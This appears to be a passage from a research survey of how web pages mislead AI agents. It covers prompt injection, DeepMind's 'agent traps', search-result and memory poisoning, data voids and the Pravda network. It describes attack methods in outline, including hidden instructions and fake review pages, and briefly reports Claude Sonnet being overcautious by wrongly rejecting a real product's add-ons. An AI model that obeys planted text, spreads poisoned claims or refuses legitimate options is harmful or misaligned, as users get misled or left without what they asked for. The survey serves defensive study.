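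*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports the opposite result. In its main test of newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each faced 16 attempts in a browser, using eight kinds of handwritten injection, and none succeeded. This count excludes a bank-balance task on which each model had stopped working once. Sixteen attempts are also very few, because an agent that fell for one attack in ten would still have about a 19% chance of resisting all of them. A further 40 attempts, modelled on attacks from earlier papers, also failed.

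The same paper tested whether resistance depended on the developer's standing instructions, which ranged from a warning that all page content was untrusted to an instruction to follow any notices on the page. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks in all 24 runs and still completed its tasks. The paper concludes that the resistance came from the model's training. In the small test by Andrews, however, Claude models usually obeyed a site once the user had told them to follow its directions, so training doesn't guarantee resistance in every setting.

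Agents also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them, and a study that doesn't measure this could count ordinary failures as successful attacks. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) therefore repeated some of its tasks on unmodified pages. It tested two web agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all four combinations made mistakes more often in the attacked runs than in the repeats.

### Google DeepMind's six classes of trap

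Researchers at Google DeepMind call web content that manipulates agents "AI agent traps", a category that includes more than instructions. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*.

| Class | What it targets | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | The agent's perception | Instructions in parts of a page that people don't see |
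| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | Emotional or authoritative wording that distorts its conclusions |
| Cognitive state | Its memory | Poisoned material in stores that the agent consults later |
| Behavioural control | Its actions | Explicit commands, for example to reveal private data |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | Content that makes many agents react at once, such as a fake financial report that sets off a wave of selling |
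| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | Misleading summaries, or so many requests for approval that the person stops checking |

The classes overlap. A hidden command to send an email would be content injection because of where it is, and behavioural control because of what it makes the agent do. Semantic manipulation needs no instruction, so it is closer to false-content poisoning.

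Co-author Franklin says that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". In one, a single manipulated email made Microsoft's M365 Copilot reveal the private information in its context. However, a proof of concept shows only that an attack is possible, and the researchers themselves describe human-in-the-loop traps as largely unexplored. The classification is therefore more useful as a list of what to test than as a guide to what users are likely to encounter.

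Memory traps can keep working after the agent has left the page. Some agents save notes and load them into the context window in later conversations. If an agent saves poisoned text as a note, the text can influence an unrelated task weeks later, even if the site has since deleted the page. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, when ChatGPT's plugins could already store conversations along with retrieved documents. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among the attacks that four research teams carried out within ten days in July. This evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, not real misuse.

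### A hard case: "Recommend this product to readers"

Suppose a shop's page for an antivirus program includes the sentence "Recommend this product to readers". Grammatically it's an instruction, but its purpose is to advertise, and it also implies that the product deserves a recommendation. All three descriptions are correct, so the wording alone isn't enough to tell whether the sentence is an injection.

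Shops pay bloggers to promote their products, and the sentence could come from a page written for those bloggers, with no thought of AI. The intended reader matters because Khodayari and colleagues counted text only if it served as an instruction to an AI system. They would probably have missed the sentence anyway, because they searched for phrases that cancel earlier instructions, change the model's role or ask for secrets. Their figures may therefore leave out a good deal of politely worded promotion.

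Hidden text is more suspicious, although plenty of it is innocent. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) traces it to site owners who put white text on a white background to rank higher in search results. Hiding the sentence would suggest that the shop meant it for software, but a model that obeys it gives the user equally bad advice whether or not it was hidden.

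When a shop's page includes a request to recommend the shop's program, the effect on the user depends on how the agent responds. An agent that reports "the shop recommends its own product" has treated the request as information about the shop. If the agent recommends the program because it is following the request, that is indirect prompt injection, even if the request is polite. The agent might also recommend the program because it takes the shop's enthusiasm as evidence of quality, in which case it has treated the request as a claim about the program. Researchers could tell the last two cases apart by replacing the request with plain praise and checking whether the agent still recommends the program.

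The fake DeBank site posed as the real service, and its hidden text told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first. Mascellino reports that in Zscaler's test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model was fooled. Filtering out the hidden text would have removed the instruction, but agents would still have read a site that falsely claimed to be DeBank.

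## Pages that make false claims

In March 2026, the team behind a televised consumer-protection investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices for people who wanted a smart health bracelet, according to *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This is false-content poisoning, which calls for different defences from indirect prompt injection.

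### Why separating instructions from data doesn't help

One defense against prompt injection is to build agents that use information from web pages but never follow commands in them. Such an agent would still repeat the wrong release year from the antivirus review, because it opened the page to find facts like that.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of content directly. They placed text in parts of a page that browsers don't display, worded either as instructions to the agent or as statements that resembled evidence. With Gemini 3 Flash, the instructions succeeded in 1 of 44 cases (2.3%) and the statements in 8 of 44 (18.2%). Most of the other 12 models resisted both, and the average success rates across all 13 were 0.3% for instructions and 2.4% for statements.

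In an earlier test, *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable website to real search results and gave them to 17 models, all from 2025 or before. Misinformation again succeeded more often than injected instructions, in 72.9% of runs on average compared with 55.3%. When GPT-5 could run its own searches, it followed none of the injected instructions but remained vulnerable to other kinds of unreliable page. A filter for instructions misses both misinformation and true evidence about a related but different question, which Zhang and colleagues tested.

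### One false article in an invented web

This weakness is hard to measure on the real web because nobody has labelled every false page and a model may remember an answer from its training. In *The Synthetic Web*, Microsoft researchers Shah and Ozgur (2026) avoided both problems by using software to generate four small webs about fictional events, with about 20 websites each and thousands of linked articles. They deliberately made 43% of the sites unreliable. The software recorded the facts of each topic, so every question had a known answer. The researchers discarded any question that a strong model could answer without searching.

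Each model attempted the remaining 587 questions ten times in each of two conditions, or 5,870 attempts per condition. In the standard condition, the search tool ranked articles by relevance. In the other, it also put one false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search. The article contained invented details, such as statistics or the names of studies, that contradicted the recorded facts. All the true articles were still available, and the agents could search almost as often as they liked.

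| Model | Accuracy, standard search | Accuracy with one false article | Tool calls, standard search | Tool calls with one false article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, almost never searched and scored close to zero in both conditions, so their results don't measure resistance to false pages.

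People answered 98% of the questions correctly in the standard condition and 93% with the false article present, so the task was still feasible. However, Shah and Ozgur tested people on only a small sample of questions from one world.

Agents made barely any more tool calls when the top article conflicted with the others, though such a conflict ought to prompt more searching. Extra tool calls didn't always help. In one run, GPT-5 made 162 of them to build a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

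The agents also reported how confident they were in each answer. Shah and Ozgur sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and measured the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers. For GPT-5, the average gap across the groups grew from 30 to 64 percentage points. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 82% while 18% of its answers were correct.

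Shah and Ozgur gave the models a prompt with no advice about checking sources, and a commercial product might do better. The accuracy figures also count mistakes of every kind, so they don't show how many wrong answers repeated the false article.

The researchers suspect that models rely too heavily on the top search result, but they couldn't test this because the false article always ranked first. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the rank in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. They built six research agents from two open-source frameworks and three models, and measured the share of the agents' reports that endorsed a false conclusion. It was 66.2% when the false documents were at the front of the search results, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of rank on Gemini 3 Flash either. Once a false page is among the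 ten or so results an agent receives, its exact position seems to matter little.

### False documents among 100,000 others

Shah and Ozgur made sure that every agent saw the false article in its search results. *Poisoning the Well*, a paper from the business-software company Salesforce, tested agents with and without that guarantee. Salesforce used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts that take many searches to find. For each question, it chose a wrong answer that another AI model had given and had a model write a document supporting it. The agents ran on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

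In the guaranteed version, software inserted the false document into the results of one of the agent's first five searches. About 80% of the final answers matched the planted answer exactly, and accuracy dropped from just over 20% to nearly zero. It made little difference which search contained the document, though the larger model recovered slightly when it appeared in the fourth or fifth.

Salesforce then mixed the 641 false documents into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones, where the agents might or might not find them. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. The company also tried less specific documents, three per question, each supporting only one fact from the question. These succeeded 18.5% of the time.

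Most of the difference between 80% and 22.9% probably arises because the larger model often didn't find the planted document. If it accepted a document it had found as readily as one the software had inserted, it must have found the planted document for about 29% of the questions.

Even with clean documents, the better of these agents answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. Both agents also used BM25, a simple retriever that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. It can easily miss true evidence that uses different words, which leaves fewer true documents to compete with a false one. Salesforce promotes its own protective software in the same article, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

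### Newer models

GPT-5 and the gpt-oss models date from August 2025. Tests of later models have produced anything from complete resistance to almost complete failure.

*DRNOISE* (2026) describes 100 tasks in which the agent has to work out an answer from scattered business records. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a given date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the right supplier, but the agent can identify it by combining certificates, schedules and arrival records. The researchers then added one short trade-publication review that named the wrong supplier. With this addition, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

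Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, on 120 shopping questions. They added 770 pages promoting fictional brands to a collection of 72,039 real ones. The pages made the same false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, as part of an ordinary guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent presented a fake brand positively, out of those in which it had seen one. Each arrow runs from the figure for an ordinary prompt to the figure for a prompt urging caution.

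| Model | Bare assertion | Ordinary guide or review | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 → 17.2 | 38.6 → 19.6 | 51.6 → 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3 → 33.3 | 47.6 → 49.2 | 46.8 → 42.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5 → 10.9 | 32.3 → 24.2 | 35.9 → 18.8 |

The cautious prompt helped Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 a good deal but made little difference to GPT-5.6-sol. A model counted as fooled even if it only called a fake brand "worth considering". Each percentage comes from at most 120 runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

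Chen and colleagues report the strongest evidence of resistance. They asked 13 models for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three search results with manipulated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product in 264 attempts, and GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 0.8%. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable, at 31.4%. Sonnet flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. GPT-5.4-mini searched very little, and the researchers suggest that it relied on its training data.

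That reliance may explain some of the disagreement. A model learns about many real products in training and can favour them over an unfamiliar brand, but it can't have learned which supplier in *DRNOISE* delivered on time. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) supports this explanation. Given only false documents, GPT-5-mini still answered 60% of questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. Every agent scored close to zero on BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers the models had not memorised. A model's prior knowledge is therefore least useful for obscure or recent facts, which are the ones people most need an agent to look up.

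It can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Bi and colleagues tested also knew real brands. The researchers created an average of five pages per fake brand and used a looser definition of success.

A model can also resist one kind of false claim and accept another. Chen and colleagues planted pages recommending made-up add-ons for AI agents. GPT-5.4-mini, which had seemed almost immune to other false claims, accepted 17 of 18, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. But Sonnet was too cautious when the researchers planted no pages and asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. It wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of ten cases.

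Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, and none of the scores should be read as theirs.

### Early stopping

An agent that finds a page stating an answer outright may have little reason to keep looking. In Salesforce's experiments, agents searched less and reported higher confidence after reading a false document. They used their remaining searches to look for confirmation of the document's claim rather than for the answer to the question. They often found none and gave the planted answer anyway.

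GPT-5.4 behaved similarly in *DRNOISE*, where its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5 once the false review was in the collection. It retrieved at least one true record in all 100 runs, but the share of runs in which it retrieved enough records to establish the right answer fell from 45% to 16%.

When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the records together with the false review, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. The model could usually resolve the conflict, but it tended to answer before it had collected the records it needed. In two of the three runs the researchers examined in detail, however, the agent gave the false answer after its searches had returned records that disproved it, so stopping early doesn't explain every failure. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28 out of 100.

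Dong and colleagues tested the effect of letting an agent decide when to stop searching. The unreliable page misled an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini in 74% of cases when it could run up to nine searches, and in 37% when it had to run all nine. The page appeared only in the first search, so every further search brought in more genuine results.

Agents stop searching too early even when nobody is trying to mislead them. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark called SeekBench, in which 76.5% of runs by search agents trained with reinforcement learning ended in an answer before the agent had enough evidence. More searching doesn't always help. According to *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), what an agent finds early influences its later queries, the documents it picks and when it stops. A false page found early could therefore lead to a one-sided selection of sources.

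Some agents react to bad evidence by searching more. Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote a new document for each query, and controlled how many of the documents were false, irrelevant or from a site that looked disreputable. They ran 12 agents on 400 questions. As the documents got worse, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano tended either to say they didn't know or to keep searching until they reached the limit of 100 tool calls. Several open-weight agents answered confidently instead. One of them, Search-R1, gave wrong answers 19.5% of the time with good documents and 79.2% with irrelevant ones.

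Unlike irrelevant documents, false ones appear to answer the question, and they were harder for some agents to reject. SpiqaDR, an agent trained to search scientific papers, declined to answer in 38.0% of runs with irrelevant documents but in only 15.2% with false ones.

These studies differ in design, which may explain why agents stopped early in some and persisted in others. In *DeepStress*, each search returned a single document, and the researchers did not make the false documents agree, so a second result would often have contradicted the first. Salesforce and *DRNOISE* used documents that stated one clear false answer, while the true answer was scattered across several sources. Shah and Ozgur found hardly any change in how much agents searched, so early stopping is common but not universal.

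Asking a misled agent to check its own answer may not help much. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of answers to questions about consumer technology on a scale from 0 to 1. Models rated their own misled answers 0.61 on average, while a separate model that didn't know about the attack rated the same answers 0.30. When the attack had failed, the two ratings differed by only 0.05.

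### Whether agents weigh their sources

Agents discount less credible sources to some extent. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 adopted a false answer from a trade publication in 84.0% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, and one from a hedged, anonymous forum post in 54.3%. An official-looking audit report was no more persuasive than the trade publication. Zhu and colleagues found that false documents misled their agents in 61.0% of cases when attributed to prestigious institutions and 46.2% when attributed to obscure ones. The gap was wider for Google's Gemini Deep Research, at 54% and 8%.

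This kind of judgment offers limited protection, because whoever writes a false page also decides how authoritative it looks. Agreement between pages also offers limited protection, because one attacker can produce them all. With Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. The sources appeared to be independent, but the researchers had produced them all. Repeating a single source had no such effect, so the model was responding to the number of seemingly independent sources. This is a problem for any defence that relies on combining sources.

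Other agents largely ignored warning signs. In *DeepStress*, Search-R1 answered 78–80% of the questions correctly whether the documents seemed to come from reputable sites or from known fake-news domains. The documents in this part of the experiment were accurate, so ignoring the site's reputation did no harm, but it could lead the agent to wrong answers when the documents are false.

A model that can spot a false document when its only task is to check it may still accept that document during a longer task. Zhu and colleagues tested research agents with false documents that five models, each with a search tool, had all classified as misleading. Three of those five models also powered the research agents. Yet with a single such document present, the agents endorsed the false conclusion in an average of 54.7% of their reports, compared with none when there was no false document.

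In the same study, agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw it before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they saw it just before writing the report. Agents that saw it early had more opportunity to find contrary evidence. Salesforce found that timing had little effect, but it varied only which of the first five searches contained the document.

Agents seldom check a claim without prompting. Bi and colleagues counted how often an agent searched for independent evidence about a fake brand and then opened a new page that wasn't part of the attack. Across all ten models, this happened in about 2% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 17% with the cautious one. Checking may be more common when the information needed for it is readily available. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) examined how models responded to a claim planted in a search snippet about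 products for sale. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted the claim at face value in at least 70% of the sampled responses in every product category. It also fact-checked the claim in 60% of responses for beauty products, where every listing included a full list of ingredients.

### The same failure inside a stored collection

Shah and Ozgur's agents and Salesforce's agents searched fixed collections of stored documents, not the live web. The researchers had added the false documents to these collections. *DRNOISE* and the shopping tests by Bi and colleagues worked the same way. So these agents were already using stored-index retrieval, and it didn't protect them.

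Real search engines might exclude some of these pages or rank them too low for an agent to find. These experiments can't show how often that would happen, because the researchers put the false documents into the collections themselves. But even a small share of false documents can mislead an agent if they match the questions people ask. In Salesforce's larger test, the 641 false documents made up less than 1% of the collection.

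## Who can write what the agent reads

Most of the experiments on false claims began with the false page already in the agent's search results or in the collection it searched. On the open web, an attacker must first get text onto a page that the search engine will return. The attacker's chance of success depends on who can write to the pages that agents read and on how much other material is available on the topic.

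### Exposure and persuasion

Suppose an attacker invents an antivirus program and wants agents to name it in their answers. Let *E* be the event that the agent receives the poisoned text (exposure), and *M* the event that its answer mentions the program. In general,

Pr[*M*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*M* | *E*] + Pr[not *E*] × Pr[*M* | not *E*],

where the vertical bar means "given". An agent that hasn't seen the poisoned text has practically no way to come up with the name of a program that doesn't exist. The second product is therefore zero, which leaves

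Pr[*M*] = Pr[*E*] × Pr[*M* | *E*].

The shorter formula wouldn't work for a well-known program, because agents mention those without any help from an attacker.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured both factors in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. In their main test of the Co-STORM system, exposure happened in 60.6% of runs, and the system mentioned the invented product in 50.6% of those. Co-STORM therefore named the product in roughly 31% of all its reports (0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307).

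Experiments that hand the agent a poisoned page set Pr[*E*], the probability of exposure, to 1, so their results can look alarming even if exposure would be rare in practice. A low overall rate can also hide a model that accepts almost any claim it reads but seldom encounters a poisoned page. Moderators, search rankings and blocklists reduce exposure, while better training and cautious prompts make the model harder to persuade. Halving either the probability of exposure or the probability that an exposed model is persuaded halves the attacker's success rate.

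### Forum posts in research reports

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. In May 2026 they released results for 176 questions on 11 topics, including the best antivirus software, how to cancel an Xfinity internet subscription and which cryptocurrency to buy. They picked topics where people value forum advice and a swindler could make money, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

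They ran the questions through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and counted the pages from eight large platforms for user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They also ran the same questions through two commercial products, where they could see only the citations.

| System | User-generated share of retrieved addresses | User-generated share of citations |
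|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| STORM | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| OmniThink | 23.4% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not visible | 12.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not visible | 0.4% |

Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages that each open system retrieved. OpenAI's product cited only three user-generated pages in 176 reports. It may rarely retrieve such pages, reject them after reading them, or use them without citing them.

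In at least 10 of the 11 topics, each open system retrieved the same user-generated page for more than one question. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question about two vacuum cleaners. But each topic consisted of one to three questions with ten rewordings of each, so much of this overlap shows only that rewording a question leads to the same sources. The sources might overlap less for questions that differ in substance.

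The researchers simulated the poisoning and published nothing on the web. Whenever a chosen public page came up in the real search results, their software added about 13 words to its snippet to promote an invented product. Otherwise, it changed nothing. The table gives the results for one altered page per topic.

| System | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
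| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attacker's text was "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports". In the tables, that range is how often reports mentioned the product when the system had been exposed to the attacker's text. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the product.

When STORM retrieved the altered page, it was slightly less likely than Co-STORM to name the product. It still named the product more often overall because it retrieved that page more often. STORM collected an average of 28 pages per question, compared with Co-STORM's 12.5. Reading more pages can help an agent recover from a false one, but it also increases the chance that the agent will retrieve one.

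Surrounding the poisoned text with genuine content gave only limited protection. In a further test, the systems received whole Reddit threads, with up to three altered threads per topic. The added text made up at most 3.9% of what they retrieved, but they still mentioned the product in 30–53% of exposed runs and 18–31% of all runs.

Exposure varied widely by topic. The systems were never exposed on weight-loss supplements, where hardly any user-generated page came up repeatedly. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sources dominate those results. Persuasion also varied. Once exposed, the three systems mentioned an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of runs but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. For antivirus software, the rates were 50% for Co-STORM, 60% for STORM and 20% for OmniThink, each based on at most 11 questions.

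In a later experiment, the team gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from online communities that discuss supplements. Exposure to the altered pages fell to 21.5%, and the system mentioned an invented compound in 10% of its reports. Among reports with exposure, however, 46.5% still mentioned one. That rate was almost as high as before, so nearly all of the improvement came from the altered pages turning up less often.

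GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the reports in all three open systems. Newer models vary widely in how they treat a false page once they have seen it, so the rates given exposure may not apply to them. The exposure rates depend more on the search results and could carry over better, but they are probably too high for a real attack using a forum post, because the simulation skipped three steps. A real post would have to get past the forum's moderators and wait to be crawled, and the search engine would have to select its text for the snippet.

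All three open systems retrieved their pages from Google's index through a service called Serper, and Google repeatedly ranked the same public threads at the top. A maintained index offers little protection against poisoned posts if it gives a high rank to the sites that carry them.

### Blocking, filtering and comparing

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three defences. The simplest was to block all eight platforms, which stops this attack completely because the agent never receives the altered page. On Co-STORM, blocking reduced the average number of pages per question from 12.5 to 10.2, a language model's rating of the reports from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity from 0.604 to 0.585.

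These are small losses, but the researchers think their metrics understate the damage. The ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes, and the diversity measure doesn't fully capture what first-hand accounts contribute. Someone who wants to cancel a subscription may learn more from other customers than from the company's help page. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. Blocking eight platforms also doesn't cover smaller forums or hacked websites, so an attacker could use those instead.

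A second defence looked for unnatural language. Some attacks on retrieval systems use strings of words chosen by an algorithm, producing gibberish that is easy to filter out. The researchers compared 300 poisoned snippets with 300 genuine ones, using three measures of how predictable a text is to a language model. The poisoned snippets were slightly more fluent, so a filter that removed awkward text would have removed more real people's posts than advertising. Even if the filter had targeted fluent text instead, the best measure would have identified the poisoned snippet in a random pair of one poisoned and one genuine snippet only about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

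The third defence compared finished reports, looking for changes from poisoning that software might detect. Poisoned reports closely resembled clean reports on the same question, with an average similarity of 0.857 for Co-STORM, compared with 0.723 between clean reports on different questions within a topic. Different questions naturally produce different reports, so comparing two clean reports on the same question would have given a stricter baseline. In practice, an agent also has no report that it knows to be clean.

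The researchers also considered having a language model inspect retrieved snippets. They estimated that checking snippets from user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every snippet would add 33–61%. They didn't measure how many poisoned snippets such a check would catch.

### An invented hot-dog champion

Attackers can also publish their own pages. In early 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s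 Best Anything*.

After the BBC published the story, Gizmodo tried the question, and Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, it named Germain but labelled the claim misinformation. Google and OpenAI had told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it.

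The companies may have corrected this answer, but a simpler explanation is that after the BBC story, a search would also have found pages stating that the claim was false. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for the best hula-hooping traffic police, and Google's AI Overview described officers whom Germain had also made up, which suggests that the general weakness remained.

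Business Insider journalist Katie Notopoulos tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. He suspects this was because more pages repeated his claim by then, including the BBC article, which explained that it was untrue. These anecdotes give no success rate, but they show that one page on a little-read site can be enough to mislead a chatbot when nothing contradicts it.

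### Topics with few sources

Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a data void. A false page about hot-dog-eating journalists has almost no competition in search results, unlike one about antivirus software, which competes with thousands of other pages.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this on the live web. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in a neutral, excited or sceptical tone. Of the answers, 31% included the page's content or a link to it.

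Some of these answers treated the claim with suspicion, and 1.4% only listed the link. Chatbots added a warning in 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the content. By these figures, about 22% of all answers contained material from an invented page without any warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made only a slight difference.

The success rate was 42.3% for the 41 pages that were moderately or highly visible to search engines. If the researchers asked the same number of questions about every claim, almost none of the successes came from the other 15 pages, which were on new sites that search engines had to discover on their own. Users were almost completely protected from pages that were missing from the index, but search engines readily indexed most of the test pages.

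The questions contained the invented terms or claims, so a real user would first have to come across these terms or claims somewhere, such as in a social media post urging readers to look them up. The 31% therefore applies to people who already have a reason to ask. The Cornell Tech questions were ones that people ask without such prompting.

### Propaganda networks

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It had about 150 sites in March 2025, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project had warned a month earlier that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. This tactic, which researchers call LLM grooming, involves flooding the web with false claims so that they enter a model's training data or the search results it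 reads.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this figure. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

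In their own test in April 2025, they entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site to support a false claim. Copilot gave almost all the answers with Pravda links, but Gemini supported false claims most often. Most of the false answers therefore can't be traced to the Pravda network through their citations, although a chatbot may have read a Pravda page without citing it.

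Fourteen of the Pravda citations came from NewsGuard's specific prompts, and twenty came from prompts the researchers modelled on obscure Pravda stories, for instance about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts, and that chatbots cite these sites when they find no better source. They describe the study as preliminary, and 416 answers to 13 prompts give far less information than answers to 416 different prompts would.

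Their result is good evidence that the network had little influence on well-covered topics, but weaker evidence about intent, because a network could deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers. In Lawfare in June 2025, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi described false stories that spread across fringe sites until they filled a data void, along with more direct attempts to corrupt chatbots. Maristany de las Casas (2025) also writes in *Talking points* that hostile states may attempt grooming by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create such voids artificially. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the flooding adds, which neither side has measured.

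If the main problem is missing coverage, reliable publishers can reduce it by writing about neglected topics. If the volume of propaganda matters more, providers need to exclude the Pravda network. Microsoft seems to have tried this with Copilot, which stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025. According to The Decoder, Copilot then began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, so the same claims were still available to it as user-generated content.

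Later audits have had mixed results. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested the free version of Claude for NewsGuard in April 2026. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to questions that ordinary users might ask, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. By then the network had nearly 300 active sites, which had published 6.3 million articles in 2025. NewsGuard considers this a sharp deterioration, since Claude had done best in its seven previous audits. But with only 20 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

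In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported on 30 questions that NPR and NewsGuard had developed from recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian claims. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but some of the AI summaries at the top of search results warranted more caution.

Public criticism of a propaganda site may also raise its search ranking. Marc Faddoul of the nonprofit AI Forensics told NewsGuard that news reports about the Pravda network could have this effect, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance. He had not measured it.

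### Writing pages for AI answers

Businesses have much the same incentive as propagandists to influence AI answers, and far more of them try. Website owners have long practised search engine optimisation, adjusting pages so that they rank higher. Generative engine optimisation is the newer practice of getting a page's content into AI answers. Much of it is harmless. For example, a vendor that states clearly which systems its antivirus program supports helps both readers and agents. It becomes poisoning when the vendor publishes invented reviews.

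Plenty of material falls between these two. Germain mentions a study of searches for the best product in a category, in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first. Such a ranking is advertising, even if it is sincere. Readers can see who wrote the post if they open it, but may not if they read only the chatbot's answer.

404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes companies that already advertise Reddit product placements as a way to change AI answers. A Reddit community for biohackers banned discussion of peptides because sellers posted so much inauthentic content. Triedman, one of the Cornell Tech researchers, told 404 Media that language models "export their trust to external content moderation strategies". Volunteer moderators therefore protect the users of AI products made by other companies.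 His co-author Zhang said moderators can hardly forbid people to recommend a restaurant, and that a planted recommendation looks like any other. Reddit replied that it has been removing manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them.

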